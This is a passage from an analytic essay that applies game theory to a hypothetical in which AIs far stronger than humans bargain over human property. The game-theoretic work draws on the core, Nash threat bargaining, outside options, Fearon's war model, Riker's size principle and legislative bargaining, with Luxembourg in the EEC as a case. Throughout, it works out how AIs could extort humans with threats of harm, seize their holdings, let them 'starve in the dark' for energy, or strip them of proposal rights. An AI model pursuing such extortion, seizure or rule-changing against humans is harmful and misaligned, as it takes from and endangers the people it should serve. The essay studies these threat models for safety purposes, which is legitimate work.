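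In the core, a null player gets zero partly because it can always secure zero by itself. Humans who can be harmed cannot do that, so they could end up with less than zero. They would be better off as a party whose interests the AIs could not affect, even if the AIs ignored them.

Kohlberg and Neyman show the same effect among three players, using a many-player extension of Nash's formula. Two players each choose one of two actions, and the third has no moves. All three get 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The third player ends up paying each of the others 2/9 not to use their threats. If the others' choices could not affect the third player's payoff, it could drop out of the game without changing what they get.

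### When the victim has nothing left to pay

A payoff of −19.5 is possible only if the humans have something besides their 10 to give up, such as labour, future income or secrets. The formula assumes that they always have enough. If the 10 is all they have, they cannot give up 29.5, and the formula fails.

The Nash product is largest at (110, 0) when the disagreement point is (99, −50) and no deal can put the humans below zero. The AIs could have had the same payoff by seizing the holding, so the threat of harm gains them nothing. The humans can still lose what they have, but their poverty protects them from further demands. That protection would be weaker if someone else cared enough to pay on their behalf.

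Threats of harm matter more when the AIs cannot take things directly. Suppose the holding is protected by encryption that no AI can break, but the AIs can still harm the humans. The humans would hand over the whole 10 to avoid the harm, and the result would again be (110, 0). Even if the AIs could only destroy the holding, and lost 1 by doing so, the humans would keep only 5.5. Preventing theft is therefore not enough to protect property, because the owner may have to give it up as ransom.

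### Whether the AIs would carry out the threat

If the humans refused to pay, the AIs would have to harm them and accept 99 when seizure would give them 110, so the humans might reasonably doubt that the AIs would do it. At the seminar Kuhn and colleagues held to mark Nash's Nobel prize, Harsanyi explained that cooperative games assume both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Selten later refined Nash's idea of equilibrium to exclude strategies that would be irrational to carry out when the time came.

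Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which threats change the result. Without threats, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 5. The first player also has an action that gives both players 0. An analysis that ignores non-credible threats still predicts (1, 5), because the first player would lose by using that action. Nash's formula gives (3, 3). If the action reduced the first player's payoff by a further 1, the formula would give (2.5, 3.5), so a threat that does more harm to the player making it is weaker but still raises that player's payoff.

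Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener must therefore make the threat plausible enough to work. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes three ways to do so: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. AIs that can make binding agreements with one another may find it easy to reduce their freedom of action, because they could sign an agreement that obliges them to punish a refusal.

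Reputation might also make threats credible. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two parties bargain over many rounds and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan even when doing so hurts it. A rational party can imitate a stubborn type that demands its share under Nash's 1953 solution and carries out its threat in every round until the other side gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, this strategy guarantees the party almost exactly that share. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, add that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem in a long relationship than in Nash's original two-stage game. The long-relationship case would apply to superintelligent AIs that expect to deal with humans for a long time.

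Even if the humans were right to disbelieve the threat of harm, their payoff would rise only to 0. The AIs need no commitment or reputation to make the threat of seizure believable, because seizing without losses leaves them with 110 instead of 100. That would change only if seizure caused them losses.

### Baselines without threats

Some writers would exclude even credible threats from the disagreement point. Treutlein, who studies cooperation between distant agents that cannot communicate, argues that it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to yield to coercion. On this view, a party facing a committed threat should measure its gains from some point other than the threatened outcome. Treutlein also gives a game in which Nash's 1953 solution leaves one player worse off than in an equilibrium with no agreement.

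A policy of refusal also has a practical advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on a website about risks of extreme suffering, points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, whereas a successful trade encourages more trade. The article therefore counts future threats among the harms of giving in.

A party must be able to recognise extortion to refuse it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out conditions for extortion based on a default, which is what would happen if nobody made a threat. The extorter must prefer the victim's surrender to any other outcome, while the victim must prefer the default to surrendering. The extorter must also prefer the default to carrying out the threat. If the default is that the AIs leave the humans alone, the AIs' threat of harm meets these conditions, because carrying it out would leave them with 99 instead of 100.

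Seizure does not meet these conditions, because it leaves the AIs better off than the default. It is robbery, and the humans cannot prevent it by refusing to concede, since the AIs get the holding either way. Harm, by contrast, is useful to the AIs only if the humans concede to avoid it, so the AIs would have no reason to threaten humans who were known never to concede.

The choice of default is open to dispute. If the AIs propose that the humans hand over 5 and keep 5, the proposal is a threat when the default is secure ownership of 10, but a generous offer when the default is free seizure. The philosophical article *Coercive Offers* discusses a test of this kind, which compares what a person gets by complying and by refusing with what would normally have happened. It rejects the test, partly because a person can be better off refusing an offer that is simply bad, such as a handful of beans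 for a cow.

Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, avoid the moral question by deriving the agreement from how open conflict would end. Their approach does not help a party that would lose everything in a conflict. Treutlein considers using the equilibrium without an agreement as the baseline, but finds that it can be unstable. In one example, a player gets 15 in equilibrium because the other two happen to pursue aims that benefit it. Those two can raise their own payoffs from 5 to 8 by working together, which reduces the first player's payoff to 5 without any threat.

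Treutlein therefore suggests another baseline, in which the other players may form any coalition and take any action that is efficient for its members, but may not make threats. Each player's disagreement payoff is the best it can get against the worst of these responses. In the case of the AIs and humans, this baseline rules out harm, because the AIs have better options for themselves. It still allows seizure, which is the most profitable thing the three AIs can do together, so the humans' disagreement payoff is 0.

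## What a small contribution or a small cost of seizure is worth

The humans' payoff is 0 only if the AIs lose nothing by seizing what the humans have. In practice, the AIs may damage what they take, spend effort getting past locks, or lose the work the humans used to do. Any such loss gives the AIs a reason to prefer an agreement, which gives the humans something to bargain over.

### A price on seizure

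Suppose again that the three AIs act as one bloc and can make 100 without the humans, who hold 10. The bloc must now pay c to take the holding. If c is below 10, the bloc can secure 110 − c by force, and the humans, who cannot prevent this, can secure nothing. Everyone together still has 110, because a peaceful handover avoids the cost. If the humans end with h, the core requires

h ≥ 0 and 110 − h ≥ 110 − c,

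so h can be anything from 0 to c. An agreement saves c, and the core does not settle who gets the saving. The Nash solution splits it equally, which gives the humans c/2.

At c = 4, the bloc could get 106 by force. The core allows the humans anything from 0 to 4, and an equal split of the 4 saved by avoiding a seizure leaves them 2. These results are the same whether the 4 would be spent on weapons or is the part of the holding that would break during the seizure, since the bloc would gain 6 either way. The humans would keep only 1 if the three AIs negotiated separately but would still seize the holding together if the talks failed, because each of the four parties would then get a quarter of the saving.

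When c is 10 or more, seizure costs the AI bloc at least as much as it brings in, so the bloc has no reason to attempt it and the humans keep their 10. The humans' share under the equal split therefore jumps from just under 5 to 10 when c reaches 10. The jump disappears if the bloc can commit to a threat that it would be hurt by carrying out, as in Nash's 1953 theory. At c = 14, seizure would leave the bloc 4 worse off and the humans 10 worse off, and under Nash's formula the humans keep 7. If the bloc can make such commitments, the humans keep all 10 only when c is at least 20.

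### Alternating offers and outside options

The humans can get anywhere from 0 to c depending on the negotiating procedure, which Nash's axioms do not describe. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value to them by d, a number slightly below 1. Suppose whoever proposes can keep x. The other party could refuse, propose in the next round and keep x then, which is worth dx now, so the proposer must offer dx. Therefore 1 − x = dx, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the split is about 53 to 47, and it approaches equality as d approaches 1. If one party minds delay less than the other, it gets more.

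A party may also have an outside option, which is something it could leave the talks to take. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Aruna, who will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan, who will pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they agree on £60,000. An offer of £59,000 from another buyer changes nothing, because Aruna would not give up £60,000 to take it. An offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000, since Mohan only has to match it. If that £65,000 offer were instead the disagreement point in Nash's formula, the price would be £67,500.

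Under the outside-option principle, an outside option affects the deal only if the party would otherwise leave to take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this prediction on real bargainers in *An outside option experiment* and found that it performed well.

Seizure is an outside option worth 10 − c to the AIs. The humans go on using their property while the talks last, a benefit that Muthoo calls an inside option. If the AIs could not seize anything, the humans would have no reason to give them any of the 10. Because the AIs can, the humans must match the value of seizure but need not offer more, so they hand over 10 − c and keep c. At c = 4, the humans keep 4, twice what they would get under the equal split.

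The result changes if nobody can use the property during the dispute. Two equally patient parties would then split the 10 equally if seizure were impossible. At c = 4, the AIs can get 6 by force, which is more than 5, so the humans still keep 4. At c = 8, the AIs can get only 2 by force, so they would not seize the property and the humans keep 5.

| Cost of seizure | Core | Equal split | Outside option, humans still using the holding | Outside option, holding frozen |
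|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Frozen property is also risky for an impatient owner. If each round of delay reduces the holding's value by 10 per cent for the humans and only 1 per cent for the AIs, the humans end with less than 1 even without a threat of seizure.

The amount c is better understood as the most the humans could keep than as a forecast of what they will keep. The calculation assumes that the AIs have to consider a human offer before they seize anything. If the AIs could instead demand the whole holding and seize it as soon as the humans refused, the humans would gain nothing by refusing and would keep roughly 0. The AIs, as the stronger side, are more likely to control the procedure.

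### Bargaining between enemies

Theorists of war use the same reasoning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to the likely result. In one example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

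More generally, let p be the probability that side A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

In the AI case, the bloc is certain to win, so p is 1. If seizure costs it 4 of the 10 at stake, it will accept any share above 0.6. Its share cannot exceed 1, so the humans keep between 0 and 4, as in the core. A party that is certain to lose therefore has something to offer, because giving in early saves the winner the cost of winning. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, concludes that, in general, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

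Fearon argues that states still go to war because they have private information about their strength, which they may misrepresent, or because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. One reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure.

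Commitment matters to the humans even after a deal, because the AIs could come back for the remaining 4. If every seizure costs 4, whatever its size, the AIs have nothing to gain by returning. But if the cost is always 40 per cent of what they take, they can demand 60 per cent of the remainder each time. The humans would keep 4 after the first demand, 1.6 after the second and 0.64 after the third. A fixed cost, such as that of breaking into a single vault, therefore protects a small remainder much better than a cost proportional to the amount taken.

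### Trade instead of conflict

Humans might also have something to sell. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that human–AI conflict is likely under current law, and that giving AIs some legal rights would make peace more profitable. They begin with a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks, meaning it tries to disempower the other permanently.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
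|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not solve it, because if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

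Courts can enforce small agreements, however. In Salib and Goldstein's second game, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their promises and 1 each if neither does. Without enforceable contracts, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, so nobody trades. With enforceable contracts, the cheater has to pay damages and both get 2, so keeping the promise is the best choice. To trade this way, AIs would need the right to make contracts, to own property so that they could keep what they earned, and to sue anyone who harmed them.

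The two sides can repeat this trade as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001 from trade, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace then becomes the best choice for both sides. They argue that a right not to be switched off would work less well, because any benefit to the AIs would be a loss to the humans, and the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

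The conclusion depends on trust, as Salib and Goldstein recognise. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best reply. A party that thought the other side equally likely to attack or trade would choose trade only if it expected more than 2,000 rounds. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

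It also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. That is true only if the parties are very patient; otherwise, no number of rounds is enough. If each round is worth d times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a gain a year away would have to be worth at least 80 per cent of the same gain today.

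A more serious problem is that the model treats the profit from an attack as a single sum and the profit from trade as income that never ends, although captured land and power stations would also keep producing income. Suppose trade brings the AIs 3 a round, and captured property would bring them 4 a round after a one-time cost of 1,000. The total from conquest would overtake the total from trade after 1,000 rounds, so patience makes conquest more attractive here. Repetition therefore favours peace only if trade brings in more per round than the captured property would.

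Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could take everything the other owned with little loss to itself, so the evidence does not cover a party with no threat power.

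### What humans could sell

AIs might at first trade with humans for resources, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would end once the AIs had bought what they wanted. Peace would then depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to become more efficient than humans at every task AIs value, though this could take a long time for some tasks, such as delicate manual work.

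Their long-term argument is based on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. Opportunity cost is the value of what the worker could have done instead. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

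Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than humans at everything, including maintaining its own servers, but maintenance takes computing time away from finding primes. It might therefore hire humans to look after the servers and give them a vaccine formula it can easily produce in return. This trade could continue however capable the AI became, as long as it was short of some resource that human workers do not need and always had a valuable use for more of it.

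But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose an hour of computing is worth 50 to the AI, and an hour of human work saves it a hundredth of that hour. The AI will pay at most 0.50. If a person needs 1 an hour to survive, the worker would starve even though both sides could gain from the trade. If the AI became ten times better at finding primes, the most it would pay would rise to 5, which supports Salib and Goldstein's view that progress can make human work more valuable. If it also became a hundred times better at maintaining servers, the most it would pay would fall to 0.05. General progress could therefore raise or lower wages.

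Alice hires Betty because there is only one Alice, but an AI can run many copies of itself, which weakens the comparison. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that an AI will be short of chips or energy instead of time. But AIs could also build chips. If they could replace an hour of computing for 5, using that hour for maintenance would cost them only 5, even if it could have found primes worth 50. The materials, land and energy for building and running more chips would then limit their growth.

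Humans need some of these resources too. Salib and Goldstein say that if AIs are short of energy, their incentive will be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The energy that keeps a worker alive would be worth more to the AIs than the worker's output.

### When trade is possible but seizure pays more

In the running example, suppose that human work adds 3 to the bloc's output. Both sides would then gain from trade at any wage between 0 and 3. But even if the humans worked for nothing, the bloc would have only 103. If it instead spent 4 to seize the holding, it would lose their work but end with 106.

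The two sides could still make a deal in which the humans give up some property. Together they have 113, and the bloc must get at least 106, so the humans can end with up to 7, including wages. If their work is worth b to the bloc, the most they can keep is b + c, as long as this is less than 10. A contribution that would end with seizure therefore protects as much property as an equal cost of seizure. The bloc would prefer buying the humans' labour to robbing them only if b + c were at least 10, so with c = 4 their work would have to be worth at least 6.

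No deal is possible if the humans need 8 to stay alive and working but can get at most 7. Their work would also give them no protection if the bloc could force them to do it, as the masters of Hume's creatures could.

Salib and Goldstein's main reply is that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore the losses from conflict. It would need cheap weapons that killed or disabled people without damaging the resources it wanted, and it would need to act before humans could destroy those resources. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of everything, which would be 22 in the running example, far more than the 10 the AIs could gain. A small holding is easier to protect in this respect, because even modest damage to the AIs' economy would outweigh its value.

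They also reply that powerful AIs might remove the conflict over energy by building fusion reactors, leaving computing power as the scarce resource. Governments could forbid AIs from improving themselves without supervision, or from getting better at certain human jobs. Humans could learn new skills and build systems that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked.

These replies are strongest for AIs roughly as powerful as humans, which are the ones Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind. A rule against self-improvement needs someone who can enforce it, and a system that destroys chip factories is a way to retaliate, so both would give humans threat power. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation gives no protection against an AI that could defeat humans at trivial cost and did not need their work. Superintelligent AIs acting together might be in that position, although Salib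 and Goldstein argue that superintelligence alone does not guarantee it.

### A small share of a large economy

Humans might need only a tiny share to live well. If the AIs' output grew from 100 to 100,000 while the humans' stayed at 10, the humans' share would fall from about 9 per cent of the total to 0.01 per cent, but their 10 could still buy as much as before. A share of 0.1 per cent would give them 100, ten times what they started with. Salib and Goldstein think trade with AIs could make humans immensely wealthy, partly because the AIs could pay them with scientific discoveries. Humans would also go on working for one another where AIs were too expensive to hire, but only if humans still had land and energy.

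The humans' share can be large and still be insecure. If the cost of seizure, c, stays at 4, the AIs still gain 6 by seizing the humans' 10, whether AI output is 100 or 100,000. Growth would protect the humans if the damage from a seizure grew with the economy, since at an output of 100,000 a loss of 0.01 per cent would cancel the gain. Otherwise, the AIs need some other reason to leave the humans alone, such as Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property to keep their own safe. That argument does not depend on human labour.

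Growth could also make the humans' property more tempting to seize. Suppose AIs learn to produce 1,000 from land and energy that are worth 10 to the humans. If the humans' ownership is secure, they can sell for any price between 10 and 1,000 and may become very rich. But if the AIs can seize the property at a cost of 4, they will not pay more than 4 for it.

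## Majority coalitions and voters who are never needed

Three AIs that do not act as one bloc could settle disputes by majority vote. Suppose each AI has one vote, the humans have none, and any two votes decide how to divide a total of 100. Everyone goes on working whatever the result, so the total stays at 100. A coalition with at least two AIs is then worth 100 and every other coalition is worth 0, so the humans are again a null player.

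The core of this game is empty. Any two of the three AIs can take the whole 100, so a division in the core would have to give each pair at least 100, or 300 in total for the three pairs. But the AIs have only 100 to divide and each belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares can add up to at most 200.

Every agreement is therefore open to a better offer. If two AIs agree on 50 each, the third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The AI that has just lost its 50 can then offer the third AI an equal split, and so on. Because no core division exists here, the proof that a null player gets zero in every core division doesn't rule out the humans receiving something during the bargaining. For example, the excluded AI could propose 55 for one of the winners, 35 for itself and 10 for the humans, and both AIs would prefer this to the 50–50 deal. But they would have no reason to include the 10, because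 they could share it between themselves.

### Riker's size principle

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker made the more definite prediction that only minimal winning coalitions form. His size principle, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, applies when one side's gain is another's loss, the players can make side payments, and everyone is rational and has perfect information. A member whose vote the others do not need would take a share of a fixed prize without adding to it. Side payments let the winners divide the prize so as to hold the coalition together, and with perfect information they know exactly which votes are enough.

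In the example, two AIs share the 100, and the third AI and the humans get none of it. If the vote can also redistribute property, the humans lose their 10 and the prize rises to 110. Riker's principle does not cover coalitions whose members may later expel one another.

The fixed prize affects the third AI more than the humans. If the AIs were choosing whom to work with, two of them would make only 60, so leaving out the third would reduce the total by 40. Leaving out the humans would not reduce the total in either case.

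Robert Butterworth challenged Riker's derivation of the size principle. Shepsle (1974) replied in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* that the principle holds up well under one reasonable theory of how such games end. The forecast therefore depends on both Riker's conditions and a theory of which outcomes are stable.

### Why coalitions include spare votes

In real social situations, Riker expected participants to form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". If they doubt their partners' loyalty, that can mean more than the minimum number needed to win. Suppose an AI needs one more vote and pays its partners in advance, and each partner has an independent 10 per cent chance of defecting. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning with one partner and a 99 per cent chance with two. If winning is worth 100, the second partner adds 9 in expected value, so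 the AI should pay for that vote if it costs less than 9.

Giving the humans a share as well would leave the chance of winning at 99 per cent. Humans could gain from uncertainty only if it were about whether their own consent was needed. If the AI thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the result would depend on human consent, it might give up to 1 per cent of the prize for that consent.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) gives another reason to pay for more votes than the rules require. In its model, one buyer pays legislators to pass a bill, and a rival then gets a last chance to buy enough of them to defeat it. Suppose there are three voters who do not care about the bill, and the rival will spend up to 10. If the first buyer pays only two voters, the rival can get the third for almost nothing and needs only one of the other two. Each of those two must therefore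 receive 10, for a total of 20. Paying all three voters 5 each costs only 15 and is enough, because the rival would then have to win over two of them at a total cost of 10.

In *Buying supermajorities in the lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2021) found that people playing lobbies bought supermajorities, as the model predicts. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out when the buyer pays a bare majority and when it pays everyone who has a vote, and corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions.

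In *Sequential legislative lobbying*, Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) study the same contest under any voting rule. In their model, a legislator who belongs to no minimal winning coalition is a null player. The rival never needs this legislator to block the bill, so paying the legislator does not make blocking more expensive, and the cheapest winning offer gives them nothing. In the three-voter example, adding humans without votes leaves the total at 15, with 5 for each voter.

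### Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers

Luxembourg was once in this position, at least on paper. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other countries' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

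*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the textbooks are wrong to conclude from this that Luxembourg was powerless. Every member had a veto during a transition period that lasted until 31 December 1965. France boycotted the Council in 1965, and Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister and the Council's president, proposed the compromise that ended the crisis. Under the compromise, when a decision threatened a member's vital interests, the Council would keep negotiating until it found a solution acceptable to all, which gave each member an informal veto. *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (Deniau 1984) dates the compromise to 29 January 1966, so Luxembourg had gone about four weeks without a veto on matters vital to it.

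Other rules also required Luxembourg's consent. The Council could amend a Commission proposal only unanimously. The other five members could pass or reject a proposal without Luxembourg, but they could not remove a clause that favoured Luxembourg and pass the rest. Constitutional measures and departures from the treaty also needed unanimity. Decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal needed 12 votes from at least four countries. If the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against, Luxembourg's vote was decisive. This one case gives it a Shapley value of 1/60.

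Luxembourg may also have gained from its alliance with Belgium and the Netherlands. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* models the three as a bloc that casts all five votes together, with any two members deciding its position. Luxembourg's Shapley value then rises from 0 to 0.10. The large countries' values do not change, so the gain comes entirely from Belgium and the Netherlands, whose values fall from 0.15 to 0.10 each. A bloc of those two alone would have been just as strong, since its four votes would still make 12 with any two large countries. Voting strength therefore does not explain why they would treat Luxembourg as an equal. Their history of cooperation might explain it, since Belgium and Luxembourg had formed an economic union in 1922 and all three had agreed on a customs union in 1944.

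Luxembourg received a veto over the most important decisions, a turn as president and, probably, a say within the bloc. Its formal rights came from a treaty that the others could not rewrite without its consent. Although it was a null player under one voting rule, it had threat power in the larger arrangement that contained that rule. The informal veto was less secure. Deniau points to the majority decision of 18 May 1982, when most members set farm prices even though Britain claimed its vital interests were at stake.

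### Baron and Ferejohn's model

Voting weights also leave out who gets to make proposals. Baron and Ferejohn's model in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) includes this, and it has become the standard model of bargaining in committees.

In the basic version, n members divide a prize of 1, and a proposal needs q votes, including the proposer's own. Each round has three steps:

1. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, with equal chances for all.
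2. The members vote at once. If at least q are in favour, the division takes effect and the game ends.
3. Otherwise, a new round begins, and delay multiplies the value of the prize by δ, a number no greater than 1.

To find out what the proposer must offer, start with what a member could expect after a rejection. The members are in identical positions, so each expects 1/n in the next round, which is worth δ/n now. A member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least δ/n. The proposer offers exactly that to q − 1 members chosen at random, gives the rest nothing, and keeps

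1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

With three patient members and majority rule, the proposer keeps two thirds, one partner gets a third, and the other member gets nothing. The partner has no reason to refuse, so agreement is immediate.

This result assumes that strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, any division can be an equilibrium if the committee is large enough and its members are patient enough, according to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory studies.

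The survey reports that real proposers take more than their partners, but much less than the model predicts. When members can talk before the proposal, the results move closer to the theory. Under majority rule, members compete for a place in the coalition by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept. Under unanimity, they talk publicly about fairness, and the divisions become more equal. AIs that could communicate easily might therefore bargain hard under majority rule.

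Some early evidence also comes from AI agents. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents by trial and reward to form teams and share a prize. After each rejected proposal, a randomly chosen agent made the next one. The agents' shares were close to the Shapley value, which gives a null player nothing.

Baron and Ferejohn also considered an open rule, under which another member may amend a proposal before the vote. A proposer may then want a larger coalition, so that fewer members have a reason to amend. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (2026), Britz and Gersbach reanalysed this case and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

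### A party that can propose but not vote

Suppose the humans still have no vote, but can sometimes make a proposal. In each round, the lottery picks the humans to propose with probability p and each AI with probability (1 − p)/3. A proposal needs two of the three AI votes to pass, and delay doesn't reduce anyone's payoff.

Let h be the humans' expected share and a be each AI's, so that 3a + h = 1. An AI will vote for any proposal that gives it at least a. When an AI proposes, it already has its own vote and buys one more for a, so the humans get nothing. When the humans propose, they have to buy two votes, and they keep 1 − 2a. Their expected share is therefore

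h = p(1 − 2a).

Since a = (1 − h)/3, this becomes 3h = p(1 + 2h), which gives

h = p/(3 − 2p).

If p is 1/4, the humans expect 10 per cent and each AI expects 30 per cent. An AI's 30 per cent is the sum of three parts. It proposes a quarter of the time and keeps 0.7, which contributes 0.175. The other two AIs propose half the time and include it in half of those proposals, giving it 0.3 each time, which contributes 0.075. The humans propose a quarter of the time and include it in two thirds of their proposals, also giving it 0.3, which contributes 0.05.

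A deadline leads to almost the same answer when many rounds remain. If the last round ends without agreement, everyone gets nothing, so whoever proposes in that round can take everything, and the humans expect 25 per cent. They expect 12.5 per cent with two rounds left and 10.4 per cent with three, and the figure approaches 10 per cent as rounds are added. Impatience raises their share slightly, because they can win votes by offering less. If each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 10 per cent, they expect 11.8 per cent.

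With a prize of 100, the humans get 40 a quarter of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so their expected share of 10 per cent is an average, not a guaranteed minimum. If they needed 10 to survive, they would have a three-in-four chance of not getting it.

The humans' share also depends on their being able to leave one AI out. Suppose that proposals need all three AI votes, or that the AIs vote as a bloc. The humans must then offer the AIs the 1 − h that the AIs expect to get by waiting, and can keep only h. The equation becomes h = p × h, so h is zero unless the humans make every proposal. The humans also get nothing if a single AI has a veto and delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, because that AI can hold out for the whole prize. In this model, as Hume suggested, a weak party does better against a divided opponent.

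### Proposal rights can support any division

The humans can expect a larger share of the prize if they propose more often. They would have to make half of all proposals to expect a quarter of the prize, and three quarters of all proposals to expect half of it.

Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proved that any division of the prize can be the players' expected shares in equilibrium, given the right set of proposal probabilities. This holds for any levels of patience and any voting rule under which a winning coalition still wins when members are added.

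The proof starts with the desired division. If the players expect those shares, each proposer does best by forming the winning coalition whose members will accept the smallest total. Averaging these plans over the lottery that picks the proposer gives each player's actual expected share. Kalandrakis then shows that some set of lottery probabilities always makes the actual shares equal the desired ones. He uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous adjustments leave at least one point unchanged.

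In one of Kalandrakis's examples, a dictator's vote is enough to pass any proposal, and the other two players' votes never matter. The dictator is also more patient, with a discount factor of 3/4 against their 1/4. Yet the dictator can end up expecting only 1/9 of the prize, while the others expect 4/9 each. When one of the others proposes, it offers the dictator 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12 and keeps 11/12. The shares work out if the dictator proposes with probability 1/33 and each of the others with probability 16/33. (The working paper gives 1/36 and 35/72, which are close but do not produce exactly these shares.)

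Voting rights still matter in Kalandrakis's result, since changing the votes while keeping the same lottery changes the shares. Votes also affect how often a weak party must propose to get a given share. If the three AIs vote as a bloc and each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 10 per cent, the humans must make about 77 per cent of the proposals to expect a quarter of the prize. If each round reduces it by only 1 per cent, they must make about 97 per cent.

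A deadline can also narrow the possible outcomes. Ambrus and Lu (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Long Finite Horizons*, study committees with equal votes and a distant deadline. A voter who never proposes gets nothing in their model, whereas without a deadline such a voter may get different shares in different equilibria. If their committee has three voters who decide by majority rule and each sometimes proposes, the two smallest shares must be equal, so a division of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is impossible.

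### Why the AIs would honour a right to propose

Kalandrakis assumes that the players cannot divide the prize by force and that they follow the rules about who proposes. Kalandrakis also accepts that a lottery may produce a distribution that is not politically viable. When applied to humans among AIs, the result depends mostly on these assumptions.

When p is 1/4, each AI expects 30 of a prize of 100. If the AIs removed the humans from the lottery, each would expect 33⅓. All three would gain, and two votes would be enough if a majority could change the rules. The humans could not regain their place by offering the AIs a better deal, because anything the humans kept would have to come from the AIs' shares. If the AIs waited until the lottery had picked the humans, the humans could still offer two of them 33⅓ each and keep 33⅓. The AIs would therefore do better to change the rule before the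 draw.

Strong members of real committees honour such rights when they would lose more than they gain by breaking them. Kalandrakis notes that small and large countries take turns as president of the European Council of Ministers equally often, although their voting weights differ. Luxembourg could rely on its turn because the treaty gave it a say in any change to the rules, and the larger countries wanted to preserve the Community. The humans would need a similar right over changes to the AIs' rules, which would itself be a veto, and some way to make the AIs respect it.

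Werner's role in 1966 suggests another reason. Rival AIs might not trust one another to make proposals, and they might accept a weak party as chair because it could not use the position to dominate them. If a deadlock would cost the AIs 5, they could pay a human chair up to 5 to prevent it. But they might also be able to use a lottery or a simple program that all of them had inspected. If that cost them 1, they would pay the humans no more than 1 for the same job.

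## Rivals who cannot bind themselves

In the voting models, the game ends once two AIs agree on a division, but in a struggle for power the winners may go on to fight each other. Suppose three rivals have power 3, 4 and 5, and the two strongest destroy the weakest. The rival with 4 then faces an opponent it cannot beat. If it foresees this, it will protect the rival with 3 out of self-interest.

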